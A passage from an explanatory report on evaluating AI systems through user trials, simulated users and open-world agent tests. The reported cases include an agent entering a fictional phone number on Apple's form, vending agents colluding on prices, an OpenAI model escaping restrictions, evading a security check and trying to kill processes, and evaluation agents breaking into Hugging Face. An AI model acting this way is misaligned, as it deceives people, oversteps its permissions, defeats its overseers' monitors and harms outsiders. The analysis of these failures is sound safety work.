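| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts gave the lowest risk scores for A and B and the highest for C. Scores can be compared only within a row, because each row has a different application and task.

There were also very few fixed prompts: five about travel, three about television and eight about meals. Seven of the meal prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. The eighth asked whether the ingredients should include cheese.

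*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three explanations for C's result. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because annotators also read the field-test conversations. On the five questions they answered for every kind of test, C's average risk was 6.30 with fixed prompts and about 2.84 in field testing. The wording of the script may also have contributed, because several prompts began with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense unless they follow a suitable reply.

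B's high field-testing score came mainly from the users. They gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but their answers on spoilers gave the lowest possible risk. Annotators found broken rules in the same conversations. Both results can be right, because NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a violation. B may have protected its users from spoilers by telling them too little, which would be a fault in the application rather than a knowledge-based error by its users.

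NIST takes the highest of an application's three scores as its overall risk score. Application C's overall score of 6.30 therefore comes entirely from eight prompts about a barbecue, although people who used C for their own meals had fewer problems.

The three examples draw on only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and Greenberg and colleagues say the scores don't yet account for uncertainty. Annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken a rule in 111 of the 741 initial judgements. Field testers said whether they were likely to cook the meal or take the trip, but nobody checked whether they did. The pilot also had no group that planned meals without AI, so it can't show whether the applications helped. In its design document, NIST envisages field tests with several thousand people and control conditions.

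### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task, so the tasks done without AI served as a comparison group. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

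The trial measured the change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (S = +19 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval +2 to +39 per cent). A trial that relied on the opinions of the developers or outside experts would have concluded that AI saved time. The developers had expected to save 24 per cent of their time and afterwards still believed they had saved 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively.

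By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34 per cent. Becker and colleagues used the estimates that developers made before the coin flip to adjust for the expected difficulty of each task, which reduced the slowdown to 19 per cent.

The team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but some of it went on writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

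Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's code was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The first of these could lead to knowledge-based errors, since a developer with a wrong idea of what the AI can do may keep using it for unsuitable tasks. The second means only that the developers were hard to help, and the last three mainly concern the AI and its surroundings. The slowdown therefore doesn't clearly support the human-factors prediction that trials mostly reveal users' misunderstandings. The recordings show what developers did but not what they believed, so we can't tell how much of the lost time came from misunderstanding.

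In preliminary tests on some of these projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the central part of a solution without help, but left out things such as documentation and important tests. A benchmark that checked only the central part would have counted many of these solutions as successes, even though a developer would still have had to finish them.

### When people refuse to work without AI

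METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
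| Second trial, newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The direction of the effect has changed, but both of the newer intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

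Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20 per cent. If the developer keeps two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 12.5 per cent on the remaining eight.

Some of this also happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he hadn't wanted to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI. This weakens the case for a slowdown across all the developers' work, but it doesn't explain why they were slower on the tasks they did submit.

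METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how much time a task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited.

The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speed-up of about 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in METR's overall estimate. This is a useful test of how much the missing tasks could matter, but the author doesn't offer it as a best guess.

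An assessor with the same problem could give everyone a fixed set of tasks, or run a short trial and pay people enough to accept either condition. METR is considering both. Assigning each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would prevent participants from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

Asking people how much faster they work is easier than running a trial but much less reliable. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. METR still runs its own surveys. METR (2026) describes them as cheap and useful for questions it couldn't otherwise study, though people struggle to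 answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

The choice of outcome also matters, because saving one person time may create work for another. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After the companies introduced coding agents, the amount of code rose by 30 per cent, but they didn't complete significantly more tasks or features. The average time between submitting a change and merging it rose by 49 per cent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at these companies may have contributed. But a trial that measured time only until a developer submitted the code would miss any extra work for reviewers. METR's first trial included the time developers spent on corrections after review, but not the reviewers' time.

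### Medical advice for the public

Many people now ask a chatbot about their health before they decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health on written cases. The system recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have treated at home.

These figures describe the system alone. Results with real patients could be worse, because a frightened person may not mention the symptom that makes a case urgent. They could also be better, because someone with severe chest pain may call an ambulance whatever the chatbot says. The written cases can't show which happens more often.

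A more recent trial suggests that how a chatbot conducts a conversation makes a difference. Barr (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned 802 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment with either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of a structured assistant. The participants held 866 conversations. All the systems used the same language model, but the structured assistant asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect and helped draw up a list of questions for the doctor.

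Clinicians who didn't know which system they were judging rated the structured assistant higher. Patients' ratings of how prepared they felt were 16.8 per cent higher with it. Both systems used the same model, so the improvement must have come from how the assistant used it.

This result fits the idea that many users' problems are knowledge-based. A patient who doesn't know which facts matter can't choose what to tell a plain chatbot, so an assistant that asks for them removes part of the difficulty. But the result would look much the same if patients knew what to say and forgot some of it, which would be a lapse. Telling the two apart would require asking patients why they left out each fact.

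The trial showed that the structured assistant was better than the plain chatbot, but it had no group that prepared without AI, so it does not show whether either tool was better than unaided preparation. Only 460 people completed the survey afterwards, and those who found the conversation useless may have been less likely to respond. Better ratings also do not establish that the appointments went better.

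### AI in the clinic

*Position*, a paper on benchmarks in clinical AI, argues that a good benchmark score should never justify using a system on patients. Many medical systems that were accurate on old records have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. The paper calls for more studies that follow patients from the start of treatment.

A cautious first trial lets patients use the system while someone watches. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Human supervisors followed every conversation live and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, as many as 3 per cent of conversations could still need stopping. The patients were highly satisfied, but the study had no comparison group, so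 it can't show whether AMIE improved their care.

A much larger test comes from Kenya, where a chain of clinics called Penda Health uses a tool, AI Consult, that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible errors. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. All the clinicians who used it said it had improved their care.

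A randomised trial then examined patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients who visited 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the AI tool and 51 without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. ReachMD gives the rates as 2.2 per cent with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the difference wasn't statistically significant, although notes and recommendations improved.

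The Kenyan trial could have missed a real benefit from better decisions because it was too small. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 16 per cent, the same proportion by which diagnostic errors fell in the earlier study, the rate would drop from 2.0 to 1.68 per cent. By the formula given earlier, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to detect that difference, and the Kenyan trial had fewer than 10,000 altogether.

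Each clinical officer saw about 94 of the trial's patients, so the patients were also not independent. Even with a correlation of 0.01 between patients of the same officer, 9,691 patients would provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. The trial could have detected a large benefit or harm, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

Fourteen days is also a short time. A news story reposted by Stealth Edit Watch describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and, with the tool's help, referred the baby to a specialist, who found a heart defect. Without the referral, the child might still have seemed well two weeks later. The story names the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much older than the best models of late 2026.

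These results don't suggest that the clinicians made knowledge-based errors. If they had badly misunderstood the tool, their notes and treatment plans probably wouldn't have improved. It is more likely that many of the errors the tool prevented wouldn't have harmed the patient within two weeks, or that treatment failed for reasons the clinicians couldn't control, such as a patient not taking the medicine.

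### Language models in place of users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight and repeat them after every update. Simulated users are useful for finding common faults and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

Simulated users are a less convincing substitute for people when the question is whether a system helps its users. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' tests could never forget a fact or consider it unimportant. Simulated users also make mistakes, as in the airline tests described earlier, and an assessor could easily blame the agent for those mistakes.

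Simulated users may be particularly bad at revealing knowledge-based problems. Like the experts in Fu and colleagues' study, a language model may have too much knowledge to foresee a misunderstanding. Its training text covers a great deal of software and medicine, so it may correctly interpret a term that confuses a patient. The developer can instruct it to act confused, but then somebody has to decide in advance what will confuse it, which inspectors find difficult.

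METR (2026) tried a related shortcut, using a language model to estimate how long work would have taken without AI. It collected 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR compared this with the time the employees spent. The results suggested that AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit and puts the true gain in productivity substantially lower, because people may use an agent for work they would never have done by hand, and the time that work would have taken them isn't time saved.

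An assessor who wants to rely on simulated users should first test them and real users on the same tasks, and check whether both groups fail on the same cases as well as equally often. For example, if real nurses get 36 of 200 cases wrong with the assistant, and simulated nurses also get 36 wrong, the two groups would share about six or seven of those cases (36 × 36 / 200) even if their failures were independent. If they share eight, the simulation has the right failure rate but hardly predicts which patients will get the wrong priority. If they share 30, the simulation is a good guide for cases of this kind, though the assessor should repeat the comparison when the system or its users change.

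Even a good simulation can't show how much people benefit from a system, because that also depends on how well they do without it. Simulated users are best used to find and fix obvious faults before a trial, so that real participants don't spend time on them.

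## Trials of agents acting in the real world

An agent that works alone for days can go wrong without a user there to notice. Researchers look for such failures by giving an agent a real job, with real accounts, customers or deadlines, and reviewing what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call such trials open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

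### Few tasks, read closely

Kapoor and colleagues define open-world evaluations by five features, none of which is decisive by itself:

| Feature | Typical agent benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Length | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One or a few |
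| Human help | Only to set up the test | Allowed when something unrelated to the tested ability blocks the agent |
| Result | An average score | A close reading of the log |

The boundary between real-world trials and sandbox tests is loose. Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a compiler in a sandbox, because it was a single very long task that people studied in detail.

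Unlike a benchmark, an open-world evaluation aims to show what an agent can do when it has enough money and help. This gives companies and governments some warning before the ability becomes cheap and common. Such an evaluation can't rank models or show how reliable they are, because an agent that succeeds in its only attempt could still have a true success rate of only 5 per cent.

Assessors should decide in advance what a success would show. The compiler that agents built cost about $20,000 and could compile Linux, a large operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first. Admirers were right that the project showed agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but critics were also right that nobody should use the product. The argument might have been shorter if the project had stated whether it was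 testing the agents' ability to do long tasks or the quality of the compiler as a product.

### An app for the App Store

In their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than in the programming, which many benchmarks cover. A developer has to obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in questionnaires and pass Apple's review.

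The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had its own virtual Mac, an email account and developer accounts. In 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed the forms and submitted everything to Apple. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The run cost just under $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without being told to save money, it handed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

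People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or the test equipment. For example, Apple prevents software from approving certain login requests, and the scaffold crashed once. Only the fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the team had given it earlier. After a hint, it found another stored key and carried on.

The agent's other error didn't interrupt the run, and the team found it only by reading the log. Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent entered one reserved for use in fiction. The error is rule-based because the agent skipped a step it could have taken, which was to ask the team for a number. If the log showed that the agent knew it had to give a real number, a coder should call the error a violation.

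The test's design may have encouraged this error, because the team had told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that needless requests for help would count against it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness matters little in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. This argument holds for the app but not for the phone number, which is evidence of the agent's honesty under this particular instruction.

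Apple's approval is weak evidence of the app's quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store page has a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The trial also didn't show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

### Scores that are too low

A benchmark that allowed no human help would have recorded this run as a failure, because the agent couldn't get past Apple's login dialog by itself. Scores on web tasks can be too low for the same reason. Some of these scores partly reflect how often an agent meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

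Small budgets can also hide an agent's ability. At $1,000 a run, 500 tasks like this one would cost $500,000 for each model, so benchmark authors choose shorter tasks or stop the agent sooner. In an open-world evaluation, researchers can let one agent continue and can remove obstacles unrelated to the question.

This help can make an agent look more independent than it is. A company that publishes apps this way will still need a person for the steps Apple reserves for people. Assessors should therefore report every intervention and the reason for it. Some reasons will be debatable, and Kapoor and colleagues say that blaming the crash on the equipment was a judgement call.

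### Research questions with no published answer

Publishing an app mostly means following other people's procedures, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job with no set procedure. They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting data unlike a model's training data. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

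The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, and compute credits. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, and Kirgis and colleagues describe the rejections as unambiguous. A group of collaborators had broadly predicted this, putting the median chance of a "weak accept" or better at 30 per cent. But nine of 11 had also expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

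They found five kinds of failure in the logs. They didn't sort them by level of error, so the last column applies the coding procedure described earlier:

| Failure | Evidence | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both relied heavily on artificial or hand-picked data | Knowledge-based |
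| Uncreative response to criticism | All 14 of the agents' internal reviews recommended rejection. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats | Cannot tell |
| Failure to start again | One agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, argued that no solution could exist, and tried no new approach in the 100 or so hours that remained | Knowledge-based |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents could check their budgets at any time, but spent less than half of the $3,000 | Rule-based or knowledge-based |
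| Instruction drift | Both papers broke the page limit, and one agent never used a paid review that its instructions called for | Rule-based |

Another coder could reasonably disagree with some of these labels. The agents acknowledged certain rules early on and later ignored them. This is rule-based under the definition for agents, but it would be a lapse in a person who had forgotten the rules. The agents may have left money unspent because they disregarded encouragement to use it, or because they did not know how much they could still do in the time left.

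The uncreative responses are the hardest to classify, because the agents already had a good diagnosis. Their internal reviewers had raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early belief.

Knowledge-based errors are prominent in this study, as human-factors research would predict for a trial. But the researchers chose tasks that no known rule covers, which made such errors likely anyway. The study also had no static audit of the same agents for comparison.

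The scaffold probably doesn't explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw many of the same problems. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

Other features of the study could have made the agents look worse. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers disclosed this and published the reviews, along with the logs for one of the two projects. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company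 limits that model's abilities in this kind of research.

Even so, the study shows how benchmarks can overstate ability. Agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. A high score on such tasks wouldn't have revealed that the agent would choose poor data and give up on its best ideas within hours.

### A shop in the office

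In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used a messaging service to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs stocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesalers.

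Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius began selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This error is rule-based, because Claudius had stated a suitable rule and then failed to follow it.

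### The same business in simulation

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of this job. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. A language model wrote the suppliers' emails, and a formula simulated the customers. For each product, the formula used a normal price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If people buy ten cans a day at $2 and the elasticity is −1.5, raising the price by 10 per cent to $2.20 reduces sales by about 15 per cent, to 8.5 cans, before the program adjusts for factors such as the weather.

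Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But some of the runs behind these averages went very badly, including at least one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing.

Backlund and Petersson didn't test Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the real shop, so the two trials can't show how well a simulated score predicts real profit. They do show which kinds of failure each setting could reveal:

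| Failure | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the facts | The agent believed that orders had arrived when they hadn't | The agent invented a payment account |
| Bizarre behaviour after a false belief | The agent "closed" the business, then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI | The agent said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed emails to company security |
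| Giving in to customers | Impossible, because the customers couldn't speak | The agent gave away discounts and free goods |
| Decline over a long run | Every model, on average, stopped selling before the run ended | One month may have been too short to show it |

The strangest behaviour in the real shop could have been predicted from the simulation, but the discounts could not, however many times Andon Labs ran it. The simulation was cheap enough to repeat, though, and the repeated runs showed how much the same model's results vary, which a single real shop can't show.

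### Better business, same weakness

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025) covers a longer trial with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers this requirement one of the most effective changes.

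Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent that had to approve financial decisions, but this helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so using one copy of a model to supervise another may be unreliable.

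The model, tools and instructions all changed during the trial, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic says its employees, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which by itself would have improved the figures. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over as testers, they got the agent to give all its products away, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

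Some of the new failures would have been very hard to foresee. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. This is a clear knowledge-based error, and a benchmark author probably wouldn't have thought of it.

Simulations can include problems that real trials have revealed. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In a later test, several agents ran competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate their prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 won with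 an average balance of $11,182, but this measure does not capture the price-fixing.

### What internal use revealed at OpenAI

Companies also learn about new models when their own staff start to use them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it did things that none of OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had shown.

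In one case, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on an internal messaging service. The model was working on a public programming contest whose instructions asked for results on a public site. It got past restrictions meant to keep it from the outside world and followed the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's. In another case, it searched for other systems' private solutions to the problem it was meant to solve, and worked around a security check that had stopped its first attempt.

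Choosing the contest's instructions over OpenAI's could be a rule-based error, but getting past the restrictions looks like a violation. The private solutions are a clearer case, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding the check.

OpenAI doesn't name the tests that missed this behaviour or give their results, but it offers a plausible explanation. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, whereas this one kept trying, and in the contest case it found a way out after about an hour. A test that ended after 30 minutes could not have revealed that failure, no matter how often OpenAI repeated it. Many of the safeguards also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

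OpenAI paused the model's use and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This replay is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI gives no numbers and designed the safeguards in response to these same incidents. It therefore provides little evidence about how the safeguards would handle kinds of misbehaviour that haven't occurred yet. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed low in severity, but in one of those cases the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

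### When a test affects outsiders

A trial under real conditions can do harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on the public site, but other contestants had already seen the new method, and several later record entries credit it. OpenAI couldn't take the information back, though nobody seems to have been harmed in this case.

An incident in July 2026 was far more serious. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company says the incident added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment. Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, an analyst's summary, lists four main changes:

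- stronger isolation for programs that a model has written
- network barriers between models and the internet
- continuous security testing, with fewer permissions for each part of the system
- wider monitoring of models' reasoning during long sessions and training runs.

Less dramatic trials can also impose on people who never agreed to take part. In AI Village, a project that gives agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Even the app experiment took up some of Apple's time. Kapoor and colleagues limited the burden by ending their rehearsals before the agent submitted anything. They also required a person's approval before the app went on sale, and warned Apple about the risk of automated spam four weeks before publishing.

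Cutting an agent off from the internet makes a trial safer but less like real use. When the ability under test is dangerous, such as hacking, safety should come first, and the assessor has to accept the limits of a sandbox. For ordinary work, it may be enough to keep only one part of the situation real. In the first phase of Project Vend, the customers were real, but the agent's emails went to Andon Labs instead of actual wholesalers. In the second phase, a person still had to make every purchase. The trial could therefore show how the agent handled persuasive customers without letting it place bad orders with strangers.

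Trials also need monitoring while the agent works. Kapoor and colleagues checked their agent once a day and found the phone number it had invented only when they later reviewed the log. They now recommend a separate monitoring agent that flags problems as they happen. Such a monitor might have prompted someone to supply a real number before the form reached Apple.

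## Combining the methods and estimating what both missed

Even a closely monitored trial misses flaws, including some that a careful reader or a fixed test would have found. An assessor who combines the methods needs to know where trials are weak. It also helps to estimate how many flaws remain after both a static audit and a trial.

### What trials miss

Small trials often miss rare problems. By the detection formula given earlier, a trial with 20 participants has an 88 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects 10 per cent of users, but only an 18 per cent chance of revealing one that affects 1 per cent. If the rarer problem makes a patient with a heart attack wait two hours, the trial will probably miss the system's most important flaw.

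Usability researchers have often considered five participants enough. In *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, Andre (2000) explains that five people find about 80 per cent of the problems if each has, on average, at least a 30 per cent chance of finding a given problem. Some studies measured averages of 32 to 42 per cent, but one study of office software measured 16 per cent. At that rate, five people would find about 58 per cent of the problems.

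Using the average chance of detection can also make a trial look more complete than it is. Suppose there are equal numbers of common and rare problems, and each participant has a 50 per cent chance of revealing each common problem and a 10 per cent chance of revealing each rare one. The average chance is 30 per cent, which implies that five participants will find 83 per cent of the problems. They will find only 69 per cent, because they will miss 3 per cent of the common problems and 59 per cent of the rare ones.

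Other flaws stay hidden because no participant triggers them. A July trial of the nurses' assistant won't show how it performs during a winter flu outbreak, however many nurses take part.

Some effects also take longer to appear than the trial lasts. Nurses may check the assistant's advice carefully in the first week and hardly at all after three months without a visible mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people can come to trust a system more than they should because severe failures are too rare to correct that trust. They also warn that an agent with a memory may store a false statement in one session and treat it as fact in later ones. Their paper is a perspective without new data, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

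Finally, a trial may reveal a failure but not its cause. If patients wait longer during the trial, the cause may be the assistant or a staff shortage at the hospital that week. In a fixed test, the assessor can change one thing at a time.

### Thoroughness and validity

To compare methods, an assessor needs to know how many of the real problems each one found and how many of its reports were real. Let P be the set of problems that a method reports and A the set of real problems in the system. Andre uses two measures from earlier work by Sears:

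thoroughness = |P ∩ A| / |A|

validity = |P ∩ A| / |P|

P ∩ A contains the problems that are both reported and real, and the bars mean "the number of". If a method reports 30 problems, including 10 of the 20 real ones, its thoroughness is 50 per cent and its validity is 33 per cent. Thoroughness is the same measure as recall, and validity the same as precision, both of which appeared earlier.

An inspector can raise thoroughness by reporting every suspicion, but validity will usually fall. In one comparison that Andre cites, with a single evaluator for each method, heuristic evaluation found 31 per cent of the problems and a cognitive walkthrough found 15 per cent. But the developer made changes to address only 17 per cent of the problems from the heuristic evaluation, compared with 73 per cent of those from the walkthrough. The share of problems addressed is an imperfect measure of validity,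 since developers may ignore real problems that are expensive to fix.

Andre multiplies thoroughness by validity to get a single effectiveness score. In the example with 30 reports, this gives 17 per cent. Assessors should still report both numbers, because a missed flaw in a medical system may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Severity can change the comparison too. Suppose a system has one flaw with a severity of 9 and nine flaws with a severity of 1. A method that finds only the nine minor flaws has a thoroughness of 90 per cent. Weighting each flaw by its severity lowers the figure to 50 per cent (9/18). Counting only severe flaws lowers it to zero, and this figure is the most useful for deciding whether to release the system.

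Andre reviewed 19 comparisons of usability methods. Seven of them compared the thoroughness of heuristic evaluation with that of other methods, and heuristic evaluation was the most thorough in six. No method consistently found the most severe problems.

### Who decides what is real

Neither measure can be exact because nobody has a complete list of the real problems. Andre says the ideal list would contain every problem that affects people in real work, and describes several substitutes. Experts can judge each report, but they may disagree. Researchers can plant known flaws, but these may be unlike natural ones. Researchers can also treat user test results as the truth, or pool the lists from all the methods.

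The last two substitutes give very different results for the study by Fu and colleagues:

| What counts as real | Inspection: thoroughness | Inspection: validity | User testing: thoroughness | User testing: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 problems on either list | 87% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| The 21 problems from user testing | 76% | 47% | 100% | 100% |

The 100 per cent figures follow from the choice of standard and say nothing about the quality of either method.

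For an AI system, reproducing the flaw is often a better standard. Someone who doesn't know which method produced a report can try to trigger the problem in a copy of the system, and the people responsible for the service can then judge how much harm it would do. Some flaws, such as the use of customers' letters without permission, never show up when the system runs, so the assessor has to check the facts against the relevant rule.

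### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then taking a second. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used this idea since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

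Suppose one method finds n₁ real flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The total number, N, is unknown. If the methods are independent, the first should find the same share of the second method's flaws as of all flaws:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Solving for N gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In Fu and colleagues' study, n₁ = 34, n₂ = 21 and m = 16, so the estimate is about 45 problems. The two methods together found 39, which leaves about six that both missed.

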